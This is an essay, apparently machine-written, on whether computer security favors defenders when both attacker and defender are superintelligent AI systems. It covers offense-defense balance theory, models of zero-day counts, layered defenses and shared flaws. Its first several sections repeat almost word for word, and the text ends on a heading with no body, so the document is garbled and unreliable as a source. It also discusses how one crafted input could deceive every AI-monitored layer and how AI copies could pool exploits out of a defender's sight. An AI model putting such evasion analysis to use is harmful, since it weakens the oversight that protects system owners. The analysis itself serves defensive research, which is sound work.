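# Whether digital security comes to favor defense between superintelligent adversaries

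## What would it mean for defense to win between superhuman systems?

Computer security is the work of keeping computers and their data under their owners' control when others try to take that control. Attackers have historically had the easier job. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) gives the usual reason: an attacker needs to find and exploit only one flaw, while a defender has to secure every asset and every way in. AI now helps both sides. The National Academies expect it to favor attackers in the near term, but think it could shift the balance toward defenders later if investment continues.

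A more speculative question is whether the defender would eventually fix every weakness, leaving the attacker nothing to use, if both were AI systems far better at computer security than any human expert. Some well-informed people think so. Others point out that a computer is a physical object with wires coming out of it, built by strangers and plugged into somebody's power grid, and they doubt that a cleverer defender could overcome this. Some of this disagreement is real, but some arises because people are using the same words to answer different questions.

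### Two data centers

Suppose AI systems A and B each run in their own data center, and A attacks B. B has to protect its confidentiality, integrity and availability, which the AI safety researcher Davidad defines in the talk *flexHEG*. Confidentiality means that no one else can read B's data. The obvious target is B's weights, the numbers that training produced and that A would need to run a copy of B. Integrity means that no one can tamper with the data. Availability means that no one can erase it or stop B from computing.

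B's attack surface is every point at which A can affect or observe B. It includes B's network connections as well as the documents B reads, the technicians who replace failed parts, and the chips B runs on.

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner forbids. Suppose one of B's programs receives messages from outside, each beginning with a number that gives its length. The program reserves that much memory and never checks the number. If A sends a message longer than its stated length, the surplus overwrites neighboring memory, including the part that determines which instruction the program runs next. The missing check is the vulnerability, and an exploit is a working method for using it, in this case a message whose surplus bytes make the program run A's commands. The flaw is a zero-day as long as A knows of it and B does not. Once B finds the flaw and corrects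 the program, that exploit no longer works on B.

Protecting one of confidentiality, integrity and availability can mean sacrificing another. B could keep its weights secret by destroying them at the first sign of intrusion. Davidad's talk describes hardware that would do something similar, a chip that permanently disables itself when it detects tampering so that nobody can extract its data. This preserves confidentiality but sacrifices availability, so A still succeeds if it only wanted to disable B. "The defender wins" therefore needs to be qualified by which of the three properties the defender has kept.

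### What the balance measures

The idea of an offense-defense balance comes from the study of war. Andrew Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, credits the political scientist Robert Jervis with starting the theory in 1978 as a way to assess how likely states are to fight. The theory involves two questions. The first is whether a country must spend more or less than a dollar on defensive forces to offset each dollar a rival spends on attacking forces. The second is whether a country with given forces does better to strike first or wait to be attacked. Where defense has the advantage, countries can make themselves safe without frightening their neighbors much, and arms races tend to settle down.

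Critics complained that the theory had no agreed definition of its central quantity and no way to measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, replied with a ratio: the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. For computers, the equivalent is the amount an attacker must spend to reach a given chance of success, divided by the amount the defender spends. If B spends $10 million a year on security and A would have to spend $50 million for an even chance of stealing the weights, the ratio is five and B is fairly well defended. If A would need only $1 million, the ratio is a tenth. The ratio can change as both budgets grow. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense Defense Balance Scale*, built simple models in which growing investment helps offense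 at low levels and defense at high ones.

Lohn repeats a rule of thumb that an invader on land needs about three times the defender's force. Rebecca Slayton (2016), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, disputed the common belief that computers instead favor the attacker. Slayton defines the balance as the benefit of offense minus its cost, compared with the benefit of defense minus its cost. All four quantities depend on who is attacking whom and for what purpose. In a companion policy brief, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), Slayton therefore concludes that a balance exists only for particular operations, with particular goals, between particular adversaries, and not for cyberspace as a whole.

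Slayton's test case was Stuxnet, the malicious software that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium centrifuges. By Slayton's estimate, it probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and it set the nuclear program back by less than three months. Intelligence was the major expense, because wrecking a centrifuge unnoticed required knowing the detailed methods and settings Iran used to control pressure in the machines, and engineers generally do not keep such knowledge on a computer. Both sides valued Iran's program at far more than they spent fighting over it, so an attack can be worth making even if it costs the attacker more than the defender.

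The dollar figures probably don't carry over to A and B, because Slayton found that skilled labor dominated the costs on both sides, and superhuman AI would make skilled labor cheap. The figures were also uncertain to begin with. Lohn mentions published cost estimates for offensive operations that differ by six orders of magnitude. The method of assessing each operation separately does carry over well, since the side with the advantage in copying B's weights may not have it in blacking out B's building for an hour.

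Lohn adds that people also use "balance" for the amount of damage attacks do, the leverage gained by threatening an attack, and even inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords or work in a facility cut off from the internet. Inconvenience matters because B could make itself very hard to attack by communicating with nobody, but it would then be useless to everyone. *Defense dominance* here therefore means a state in which a defender with ability and resources comparable to the attacker's can reliably stop attacks without unacceptable expense or inconvenience.

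### Software, machine, strategy

In its narrowest sense, "defense wins" is a claim about software alone. It means that B's programs can reach a state in which no input from A makes them do something B's owner has forbidden. This assumes that B's chips carry out instructions as their manual describes.

Defending a whole machine involves more than defending its software. B runs on hardware that somebody designed, manufactured and shipped, and that hardware needs electricity and gives off heat and radio noise as it runs. A might have altered a chip at the factory, or might cut a cable. Flawless software prevents neither, so the claim that defense wins can be true of the software but false of the whole machine.

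The third claim is strategic, that attacking is not worthwhile. It can hold when the other two fail, and vice versa. A might leave B's data center alone even if it could break in, because the attempt would take too many resources or invite retaliation. B's side might also lose even if its data center is impregnable. Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), in comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, argues that a power grid that resists superintelligent hacking does not help a country much against a much larger army of robots.

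An argument for one of these claims is regularly taken as support for another, and the slide usually runs from software to everything else.

### Why equal ability matters

The definition of defense dominance assumes two sides of roughly equal ability and resources. A superhuman attacker would presumably get into the computers of a small town's school system, but this would show only that the attacker was better. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) discusses defenders much like this, companies with old software and thinly staffed security teams, which it calls "trailing-edge organizations." The paper grants that AI may bring mathematically verified software to some well-equipped companies, but most companies are not well equipped. Whether defense wins between A and B may make little practical difference to them for a long time.

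"Equal" is also harder to define than it looks. Lohn observes that a smarter model can lose to a faster one if the contest is a race, or to a cheaper one if volume decides it, and that the better model has no advantage on a simple enough task. Equality also depends on who has access to the strongest systems, which may stay with a few organizations or spread to everyone. If there is one leader and many followers, most defenders face a stronger attacker.

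The assumption matters more for some defenses than for others. If B is safe because it finds its own flaws before A does, a modest deficit in skill or computing time will eventually let A find one first. If B instead relies on a correct mathematical proof, the proof still holds even when A is more intelligent. Much of the case that defense will eventually win depends on B moving from finding flaws first to relying on proofs.

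### Who thinks what

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is among the most optimistic. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which a superhuman AI overpowers humanity, he calls the endgame of cybersecurity "very defense-favoring". Buterin concedes that a superintelligent bug finder would find many bugs if only the attacker had it. But he argues that if such tools are openly available, developers will run them too and remove the bugs before they release the code. He expects two kinds of bug to survive, those that arise because human intentions are complicated and hard to state, and those in unimportant software where people would rather have more features than more security. He thinks neither kind would let an attacker take over a system on which lives depend.

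Part of the evidence for this is thin. Buterin extrapolates a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code from an AI-compiled survey, but the number of bugs could stay constant if the amount of code grows as fast as the rate falls. The exemption for critical systems also seems hasty to me, even on its own terms, since the owners of a power station have complicated intentions too.

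## What would it mean for defense to win between superhuman systems?

Computer security means keeping computers and their data under their owners' control when others try to take it. Attackers have historically had the easier job. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that an attacker needs to find and use only one flaw, while a defender has to secure every asset and every way in. Artificial intelligence now helps both sides. The National Academies expect it to favor attackers in the near term, but think it could shift the balance toward defenders later if investment continues.

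A more distant and speculative question is what happens when attacker and defender are both AI systems far better at computer security than any human expert. Some well-informed people think the defender would eventually fix everything, leaving the attacker nothing to use. Others doubt that a clever defender could do this, because a computer is a physical object with wires coming out of it, built by strangers and plugged into somebody's power grid. Some of this disagreement is real, but some arises because people are using the same words to answer different questions.

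### Two data centers

Suppose an AI system, A, attacks another, B, and each runs in its own data center. B has to protect three things, which the AI safety researcher Davidad defines in the talk *flexHEG*. Confidentiality means that no one else can read B's data. The obvious target is B's weights, the numbers produced by training, which A would need to run a copy of B. Integrity means that no one can tamper with the data. Availability means that no one can erase it or stop B from computing.

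B's attack surface is every point at which A can affect or observe B. It includes B's network connections, the documents B reads, the technicians who replace its failed parts, and its chips.

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner forbids. Suppose one of B's programs receives messages from outside, each of which opens with a number giving its length. The program reserves that much memory without checking the number against the message's actual length. If A sends a message longer than its stated length, the surplus spills into neighboring memory, including the part that determines which instruction the program runs next. The missing check is the vulnerability, and an exploit is a working method for using it, in this case a message whose surplus bytes make the program run A's commands. As long as A knows of the flaw and B does not, the flaw is a zero-day.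 Once B finds and fixes the flaw, that exploit no longer works on B.

A claim that the defender wins needs to specify which of confidentiality, integrity and availability the defender has kept, because protecting one can mean losing another. B could keep its weights secret by destroying them at the first sign of intrusion. Davidad's talk describes hardware that would do something similar, a chip that permanently disables itself when it detects tampering so that nobody can extract its data. This preserves confidentiality but not availability, so A still succeeds if it only wanted B out of action.

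### What the balance measures

The idea of an offense-defense balance comes from the study of war. Andrew Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, credits the political scientist Robert Jervis with starting the theory in 1978, as a way to assess how likely states are to fight. The theory contains two separate questions. The first is whether a country must spend more or less than a dollar on defensive forces to offset each dollar a rival spends on attacking forces. The second is whether a country with given forces does better to strike first or wait to be attacked. Where defense has the advantage, countries can make themselves safe without frightening their neighbors much, and arms races tend to settle down.

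Critics complained that offense-defense theory had no agreed definition of the balance and no way to measure it. In response, *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. For computers, the equivalent ratio is the amount an attacker must spend to reach a given chance of success, divided by the amount the defender spends. If B spends $10 million a year on security and A would have to spend $50 million for an even chance of stealing the weights, the ratio is five and B is fairly well protected. If A would need only $1 million, the ratio is a tenth. The ratio can change as both budgets grow. *How Does the Offense Defense Balance Scale* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) presents simple models in which growing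 investment helps offense at low levels and defense at high ones.

Lohn repeats a rule of thumb that an invader on land needs about three times the defender's force. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2016), Rebecca Slayton disputed the common belief that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace. Slayton defines the balance as the benefit of offense minus its cost, compared with the benefit of defense minus its cost. All four quantities depend on who is attacking whom and for what purpose. In a companion policy brief, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), Slayton therefore concludes that it makes sense to speak of a balance only for particular operations, with particular goals, between particular adversaries.

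Slayton's test case was Stuxnet, the malicious software that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium centrifuges. By Slayton's estimate, it probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and it set the nuclear program back by less than three months. The main expense was intelligence. To disrupt the centrifuges covertly, the attackers had to know the detailed methods and settings that Iran used to control pressure in them, and engineers generally don't keep such knowledge on a computer. But both sides valued Iran's program at far more than they spent on the fight over it, so an attack can be worth making even if it costs the attacker more than the defender.

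The costs probably don't carry over to A and B, because Slayton found that skilled labor dominated them on both sides, and superhuman AI would make skilled labor cheap. Such figures were never firm, and Lohn mentions cost estimates for offensive operations that differ by six orders of magnitude. The method of assessing each operation separately carries over well, because the side with the advantage in copying B's weights might not have it in blacking out B's building for an hour.

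Lohn adds that people also use "balance" for the amount of damage attacks do, for the leverage that a threat of attack provides, and for inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords. Inconvenience matters because B could make itself very hard to attack by communicating with nobody, but it would then be of little use to anyone. *Defense dominance* therefore means a state in which a defender of comparable ability and resources can reliably stop attacks without unacceptable expense or loss of usefulness.

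### Software, machine, strategy

The narrowest claim people make when they say "defense wins" is about software alone. They claim that B's programs can reach a point where no input from A makes them do something B's owner has forbidden, assuming that B's chips carry out instructions correctly.

Defending a whole machine involves more than defending its software. B runs on hardware that somebody designed, manufactured and shipped. That hardware needs electricity, and it gives off heat and radio noise while it works. A might have altered a chip at the factory, or might cut a cable. Flawless software prevents neither, so the claim can be true of software but false of the whole machine.

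The strategic claim is that attacking is not worthwhile. A might leave B's data center alone even if it could break in, because the attempt would take too many resources or invite retaliation. B's side might also lose even if its data center could not be breached. In comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2025) argues that a power grid that resists superintelligent hacking does not save a country from a far larger army of robots.

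### Why equal ability matters

Defense dominance, as defined above, assumes two sides of roughly equal ability and resources. Without that assumption, the question is much less interesting. A superhuman attacker would presumably get into the computers of a small town's school system, but this would show only that the attacker was more capable. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) discusses similar defenders, which it calls "trailing-edge organizations", with old software and poorly staffed security teams. Some well-equipped companies may become able to formally verify all their software, using machine-checked proofs that programs meet their written specifications, but the paper argues that most companies are nowhere near this.

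"Equal" is also hard to define. Lohn observes that a smarter model can lose to a faster one in a race, or to a cheaper one if volume decides the contest, and that the smarter model may have no advantage on a simple enough task. Equality also depends on who has access to the strongest systems. These may stay with a few organizations or spread widely, and if one organization is far ahead, everyone else has to defend against a stronger opponent.

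Some defenses depend on the assumption more than others. If B stays safe by finding its own flaws before A does, a modest deficit in skill or computing time will sooner or later let A find one first. A correct mathematical proof that B is safe would hold however intelligent A was. Much of the case for an eventual defensive victory depends on B using such proofs instead of searching for flaws.

### Who thinks what

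Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls the endgame of cybersecurity "very defense-favoring" in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which a superhuman AI wipes out humanity. Buterin concedes that if only the attacker had a superintelligent bug finder, it would find many bugs. But if such tools are openly available, he argues, developers will use them too and remove the bugs before releasing the code. The surviving bugs would be those that arise because human intentions are complicated and hard to model, and those in unimportant software, where people would rather have more features than more security. Buterin thinks neither kind would let an attacker take over a system on which lives depend.

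Part of the evidence for this is thin. Buterin extrapolates a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code from a survey that an AI tool compiled, but the total number of bugs could stay constant if the amount of code grows as fast as the rate falls. The exemption for critical systems also seems too quick, since the operators of a power station have complicated intentions too. Buterin's better argument is that anyone who credits a hundred million superintelligent copies with near-unlimited power to attack should expect them to be able to write sound code. That is a fair reply to the scenario, but it does not establish that sound code is enough, and Buterin says that hardware standards will also have to rise a great deal.

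Davidad is just as confident about software, citing HACMS, a project of the US defense research agency DARPA. Davidad says it showed in the 2010s that engineers can build software with no exploitable bugs, and that when both sides are at maximum capability, "the defender just wins." Davidad finds it "less clearly possible" to secure hardware against physical and electromagnetic attack, but is still hopeful because signals weaken with distance and any volume has a bounded surface. On this view, a designer should be able to list every channel through which information could leak and mask each one with noise. The weak point in this argument is the assumption that the designer can find every channel.

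Kokotajlo thinks that with AI, offense generally beats defense "in the relevant sense". This claim is about rivalry between AI powers at large, so Kokotajlo could accept everything Davidad believes about software and still hold it.

Lohn collects nine arguments for a defensive advantage and nine for an offensive one, and considers how AI would change each. The defensive arguments include that defenders lay out the network, can watch it and can recover from damage, while attackers need time and risk escalation. The offensive arguments include that attackers choose the target, the moment and the goal, while defenders have to keep their systems running and deal with more bureaucracy. Lohn concludes that there is no single answer because attackers and defenders have too many different aims. A shorter version published by CSET, the Georgetown research center where Lohn works, describes a defensive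 advantage as possible but "far from guaranteed".

Several of the eighteen arguments are about human institutions, and bureaucracy at least should matter less between A and B. Two of the others apply to different layouts: attackers need only one success when there are many separate entrances, and they must penetrate all defenses when the barriers are in a row. Suppose that A has a 1 percent chance of defeating any given barrier, independently of the others. If B has a hundred separate entrances with one barrier each, A's chance of getting in is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If B has a single entrance with two barriers in a row, the chance is 0.01², or one in ten thousand. B has the considerable advantage of deciding how many entrances to have, but the second figure is far too low if one flaw defeats both barriers.

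### What no amount of intelligence can do

Lohn also sorts possible futures by how far AI advances. At the "status quo" level, AI is a fallible assistant to human specialists. At the next level it is reliable enough to work unsupervised, and at the one after that it matches the best human experts. Beyond these lies the level that Lohn names "hard limits", where AI surpasses every expert and the remaining constraints are those of mathematics and physics. A and B belong here. (Lohn mentions a further level, at which AI breaks what people now believe to be hard limits, and leaves it out of the analysis as improbable and nearly impossible to reason about.)

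A faces some hard limits. It cannot guess a random password faster than its computing power allows, and it cannot break software directly if B holds a valid proof that the software is secure. But such a proof rests on assumptions, typically that the hardware works properly, so A can try to get around it by causing a chip to misbehave. Lohn still counts these proofs as progress for the defender, because guarding the assumptions is a smaller job than guarding all the software. Most encryption in use today has no proof of security, though experts believe it is hard to break.

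Bandwidth is a simple example of the same pattern. If B's weights take up one terabyte and the only link out of the building carries one megabyte per second, copying them takes a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. A can't make the link carry more data, however intelligent it is, but it could compress the weights, settle for a rougher copy, or find a second way out of the building. Lohn expects a sufficiently intelligent attacker to look for unforeseen ways to invalidate the assumptions behind a limit rather than try to overcome the limit itself.

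## What happens when both sides search harder?

Defenders usually protect software by searching for flaws and fixing them before an attacker finds them. Suppose both sides become ten times better at searching. The attacker would find more flaws, but the defender would already have fixed more of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* shows why better searching on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

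### Counting zero-days

Let N be the number of vulnerabilities in the defender's software, A the attacker's search effort (A no longer stands for the attacker itself) and D the defender's search effort. One unit of effort finds one vulnerability on average until none are left. The attacker therefore finds min(N, A) of them, which means A or N, whichever is smaller. The defender finds min(N, D) and misses the rest. If the two searches are unrelated, each flaw the attacker finds has a chance of (N − min(N, D)) / N of being one that the defender missed. Multiplying the two gives the number of zero-days the attacker can expect:

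min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

If there are 100 vulnerabilities and both sides search with equal effort, then at effort 10 each side finds 10 of them. The defender has missed 90 percent, so the attacker can expect 9 of its 10 to be zero-days. The expected number of zero-days peaks at 25 at effort 50, falls back to 9 at effort 90, and reaches zero at effort 100.

The fall comes late, though. When both sides use 99 units of effort, the attacker still expects to find about one zero-day, which may be all it needs. The ratio of effort favors the attacker even more. To expect one zero-day, the attacker needs 2 units of effort against a defender who has used 50, and 10 units against a defender who has used 90. The attacker has to match the defender's effort only when the defender has found 99 of the 100 flaws.

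Garfinkel and Dafoe trace this rise and fall to four conditions, and find the same pattern in a model of armies defending a border. *Local defense superiority* means that an attack fails wherever the defender has full coverage, as an exploit fails once the defender has fixed the flaw. *Gap exploitation* means that at low effort the attacker will find some places the defender has not covered. *Defensive saturation* means that enough effort covers every place. *Aggregative success* means that the attack as a whole achieves something unless it fails everywhere.

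Missile defense probably lacks saturation. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting, 4 percent of the missiles get through. That is 4 out of 100 but 40 out of 1,000, so the attacker gains when both sides build more. A software fix is better than an interceptor because it stops every later use of the flaw. Defenses that catch only a fraction of attacks, such as filters for malicious messages, behave more like interceptors.

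### Sparse and dense search

A very small search by the defender is nearly useless. If the defender has found one flaw in a hundred, 99 percent of the flaws the attacker finds will still work. In the mid-2000s, Rescorla argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* that real software was roughly in this state, and that finding and publishing flaws might do more harm than good.

Publishing a fix also tells attackers about the flaw, and they can then break into machines whose owners are slow to install the fix. If the finder keeps quiet, the flaw causes harm only if an attacker discovers it independently, which has probability p. Publishing therefore reduces the expected damage only if p × (damage from secret use + damage after publication) is greater than the damage after publication. If p is 5 percent, secret use would have to do more than 19 times as much damage as the attacks that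 follow publication.

Rescorla estimated p from a public database of flaws. If searching were using up the supply, discoveries in any one version of a program should become rarer as that version ages. Rescorla found no clear decline in four operating systems. The interpretation of the whole dataset most favorable to depletion gave flaws a half-life of about two and a half years, but the data were also consistent with no depletion at all. Rescorla had no independent measure of how many people were searching, however, and a growing number of searchers could hide a shrinking supply.

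Ozment, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, replied with better records from one operating system, OpenBSD, in which the supply of flaws did seem to shrink. Ozment also found that independent researchers had reported the same flaw in about 8 percent of the Microsoft cases that credited an outside finder. That overlap is too large to ignore but far from complete. The rate may have risen since then. Naked Security, a news site run by the security company Sophos, reported, citing *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), that the share of Chrome flaws found more than once rose from 2 percent in 2009 to 19.1 percent in 2016.

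Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, describes the difference as one between sparse and dense sampling. Skilled people are scarce and there is a lot of code, so each side has examined only a little of it, and mostly different parts. AI can examine nearly all of it. Rescorla's conclusion could therefore be right for human searchers but not for superhuman ones. Even dense sampling misses some flaws, though. Chauvin guesses that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, together with earlier tools, found 70 to 80 percent of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. In the model, if each side finds 75 of 100 flaws, an equally capable attacker has about 19 zero-days.

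### Do both sides find the same flaws?

That figure assumes the two searches are unrelated. If the attacker and defender tend to find the same flaws, the attacker has fewer zero-days. At the extreme, if equal searchers find identical flaws, the attacker never has any. But an attacker who knows what the defender has already covered can look elsewhere. The table gives the expected number of zero-days for 100 flaws and equal effort.

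| Effort on each side | Identical finds | Unrelated finds | Attacker avoids everything the defender found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Overlap makes a great difference in the middle of the contest and none at the end, when there is nothing left to find.

Ozment lists several reasons to expect overlap. Searchers use similar tools, the security-critical part of a program may be small, and news of a new type of flaw prompts everyone to look for more examples. AI seems to strengthen the effect. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search 20 software projects and compared their findings with the bugs that human maintainers fixed over 18 months. Within the same type of bug, runs of one OpenAI model overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times more than with the maintainers' fixes. The study covered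 bugs of every kind, but if security flaws behave similarly, overlap gives human defenders little protection against an AI attacker and gives defenders using AI much more.

Even the same model finds different flaws from one run to the next, though. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, ran 24 combinations of model and supporting software over one codebase, twice each. Their overlap figures imply that one run missed between a tenth and a half of what the other run of the same combination found. Over its two runs, no combination found more than about 60 percent of the 265 confirmed flaws, and 14 percent of the flaws turned up with only one model.

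Repeating the search and mixing models both help find more flaws. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tests whether cheaper models can find 95 flaws that AI had already discovered. Four passes by the best model found 65 of them, while one pass by each of four leading models found an expected 68. Together, the forty runs that had information about the code's context found 84.

A superhuman defender could presumably do far more than forty runs, but a superhuman attacker would try to search differently from the defender. Chauvin notes that attackers already do this with fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs. They concentrate on code that defenders are known not to fuzz. So overlap between two copies of the same AI helps the defender only as long as the attacker has no easy way to reduce it.

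### New code and harder flaws

The model also assumes that nobody adds flaws during the search, but most software keeps changing. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* likewise specifies a *fixed* system when it says that the number of vulnerabilities is finite.

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models a stock of hidden flaws that new code refills. Searching eventually empties the stock if the refilling stops, but otherwise some flaws always remain. Suppose developers add ten flaws a month and the defender takes two months, on average, to find and fix each one. The stock settles at 20. If the defender becomes ten times faster and takes six days, it settles at 2.

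If an attacker now searches as fast as the defender, it finds half of the new flaws first, which gives it five new zero-days a month however fast both sides search. But each zero-day lasts less time when they search faster. When both sides are slow, a zero-day lasts two months on average after the attacker finds it, so the attacker has ten available at any time. When both are ten times faster, each lasts six days and the attacker has only one available. Steady new code therefore keeps the defender from reaching saturation, but faster searching by both sides still brings it closer.

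Whether six days is short enough depends on the attack. With the slow network link described earlier, copying a terabyte of weights takes eleven and a half days, so the defender would usually close the flaw first. Wiping a disk takes much less time. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats discovery as a similar race, but lets the attacker choose its effort after seeing the defense. The attacker puts in that effort up front and benefits only while the exploit remains usable. If the defender closes flaws fast enough, the search is not worth the effort, even though flaws still exist.

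AI could also lead developers to introduce flaws faster. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) considers a case in which AI quadruples the rate at which vulnerabilities arrive and the speed of both attack and defense. The long-run attack surface stays the same. In the example above, developers would add forty flaws a month, and the attacker would again have ten zero-days available.

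It matters a great deal whether AI writes better code or only more of it. Schneier observes in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that programs people quickly generate with AI are generally full of new flaws. Two superhuman systems would presumably write better code. The defender could also search new code for flaws before using it, which Chauvin expects to become normal, or stop changing its most important programs. But change can also help the defender. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) points out that software can become obsolete before attackers discover its flaws.

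Finding flaws faster does not help much if fixing them remains slow. In Faghani's model, a backlog grows whenever usable reports arrive faster than an organization can handle them. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) reaches a stricter condition by letting the number of attackers grow around each open flaw. The expected number of exploits stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both discovery and patching.

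A harder objection is that N may depend on how capable the searcher is. A program that never changes has a finite number of flaws, but the defender does not know that number, and a more capable attacker may recognize flaws that no earlier system could. The defender might find all 100 flaws visible to one generation of AI and then learn that the next generation can see 130. Chauvin doubts that this will happen on a large scale, because most severe flaws are easy to spot once someone reads the right piece of code. The likely exceptions include errors that depend on the exact timing of events and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols. Chauvin's guess seems reasonable for ordinary software, but nobody has yet observed attackers this capable.

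The assumption that each unit of effort finds another flaw is also optimistic, because searchers may increasingly rediscover flaws they already know. Suppose each unit of effort lands on one of the 100 flaws at random, including those the searcher has already found. Finding 90 of them then takes about 230 units instead of 90, and finding 99 takes about 460. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that diminishing returns leave the basic rise and fall in place. However, the last few flaws, which matter most to the defender, take much more effort to find.

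### Adding layers

A defender who cannot be sure of finding every flaw can make the attacker get past several defenses. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2026) asks how well this works against huge numbers of AI attacks that are all different.

Suppose there are n layers and each fails against a given attack with probability p, independently of the others. One attack gets through all of them with probability pⁿ. If N now stands for the number of attacks, the chance that they all fail is (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ. The chance of at least one breach is therefore

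L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

When L is small, it is close to N × pⁿ. Each new attack adds to the risk, but each new layer multiplies the risk by p. If p is one in ten, three more layers cancel out a thousandfold increase in attacks.

Weak layers also work if there are enough of them. In one of Lohn's examples, ten layers that each fail 43 percent of the time keep the risk from five attacks at about one in a thousand. By the same formula, 27 such layers would keep the risk about that low against five million attacks, and 43 layers would do so against five trillion.

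Lohn also considers layers that merely delay the attacker while the defender tries to detect it. The speed of detection relative to the speed of attack then matters most. If the attacker has a 37 percent chance of passing each of ten layers unnoticed, it passes all ten about once in 22,000 tries. If the relative speed of detection is halved, it passes all ten about once in 150 tries. If both sides speed up equally, the chance per attempt does not change, but the attacker can make more attempts, which a few more layers can offset.

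The calculation applies to a single route into the system, but attackers can usually choose among several, as the Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* points out. Suppose 99 routes have ten layers, one has two, and every layer fails one time in ten. An attack through the two-layer route has a 1 percent chance of success, about a million times the chance on all the others combined. Adding layers therefore doesn't help the defender much unless they are added to the weakest route.

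### Attackers that learn

Assuming that attacks are independent favors the defender, because an attacker who gets past 14 layers and fails at the 15th has to start again. A capable attacker would remember how it beat the first 14. If p, the chance of beating one layer on one try, is 5 percent, beating all 15 layers in a single attempt takes about 3 × 10¹⁹ tries on average, while beating them one at a time and keeping each success takes about 300.

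Layers lose almost all of their exponential advantage against an attacker that learns, unless the defender can detect the attacker and undo its progress. Lohn models this by giving the defender a chance of detecting each failed attempt. When the defender detects an attacker, it removes the attacker and repairs every layer. In an example with 15 layers, 100,000 attackers, a 5 percent chance of breaking a layer on each try, and a 5 percent chance of detection, Lohn puts the chance of any breach below 5 percent.

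That estimate is much too low. Lohn calculates how many failed attempts an average attacker makes, which is 285, and then finds the chance of making 285 attempts unnoticed. But some attackers are lucky and need far fewer attempts, and they are the most likely to escape detection. The correct method is to calculate the chance that an attacker breaks each layer before being caught. With these numbers, that chance is about 51 percent for one layer and about one in 22,000 for 15 layers in a row. Four or five of the 100,000 attackers should therefore get through, and the chance of at least one breach is about 99 percent.

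Lohn's general conclusion still holds after the correction, since 22 layers bring the risk back below 5 percent and each further layer roughly halves it. The advice about where to spend money changes more. Lohn calculates that doubling the detection rate reduces the risk to around one in a hundred million, but the corrected figure is about 1 percent. Doubling the number of layers to 30 reduces the risk further, to about one in 5,000.

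Lohn also assumes that attackers do not share what they learn, because a defender might overhear them. That is plausible for rival criminals but much less so for 100,000 copies of one AI system, which could pool their discoveries privately. Expelling one copy would then leave the others with the same information, so the defender would have to make that information useless by removing the flaw itself or replacing a stolen password.

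### One flaw in every layer

All these calculations need the layers to fail separately. Suppose instead that there is a probability c that the attacker has a single flaw that defeats all of them. The formula for independent attacks becomes

L = c + (1 − c) × [1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ]

Adding defensive layers shrinks only the second term, so L can never fall below c. With a million attacks, layers that each fail one time in ten, and a c of 1 percent, eight layers give a breach risk of about 2 percent and ten give 1.01 percent. Another hundred layers would lower the risk by only about 0.01 percentage points.

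Fifteen security products may share a flaw because they run on the same operating system or the same kind of chip. Faghani lists shared administrator passwords, central login systems and the right to install software among the links that let one compromise spread to others. If copies of the same AI monitor every layer, an input that deceives one copy may deceive them all. In 2025, Lohn had already included both "systematic" and "systemic" vulnerabilities among the attacker's advantages.

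A superhuman attacker would surely look for such flaws. Each layer the defender adds makes it harder to break through the layers one by one, but finding a flaw they share stays about as hard as before, so a good defense in depth gives the attacker more reason to search for shared flaws. This means that c grows with the attacker's effort instead of staying fixed, and the first model applies again, to a smaller set of flaws that matter much more.

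The defender can search for these flaws too, and it has the advantage of choosing the components. It can build layers from different hardware and separately written code, and concentrate its best work on the few parts the layers still share. But some system must be able to configure and repair every layer. Lohn's learning model depends on such a system, since the defender restores all 15 layers after each detection. An attacker that took over the repair system would not need to defeat the layers.

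## Are AI bug hunts using up the supply of vulnerabilities?

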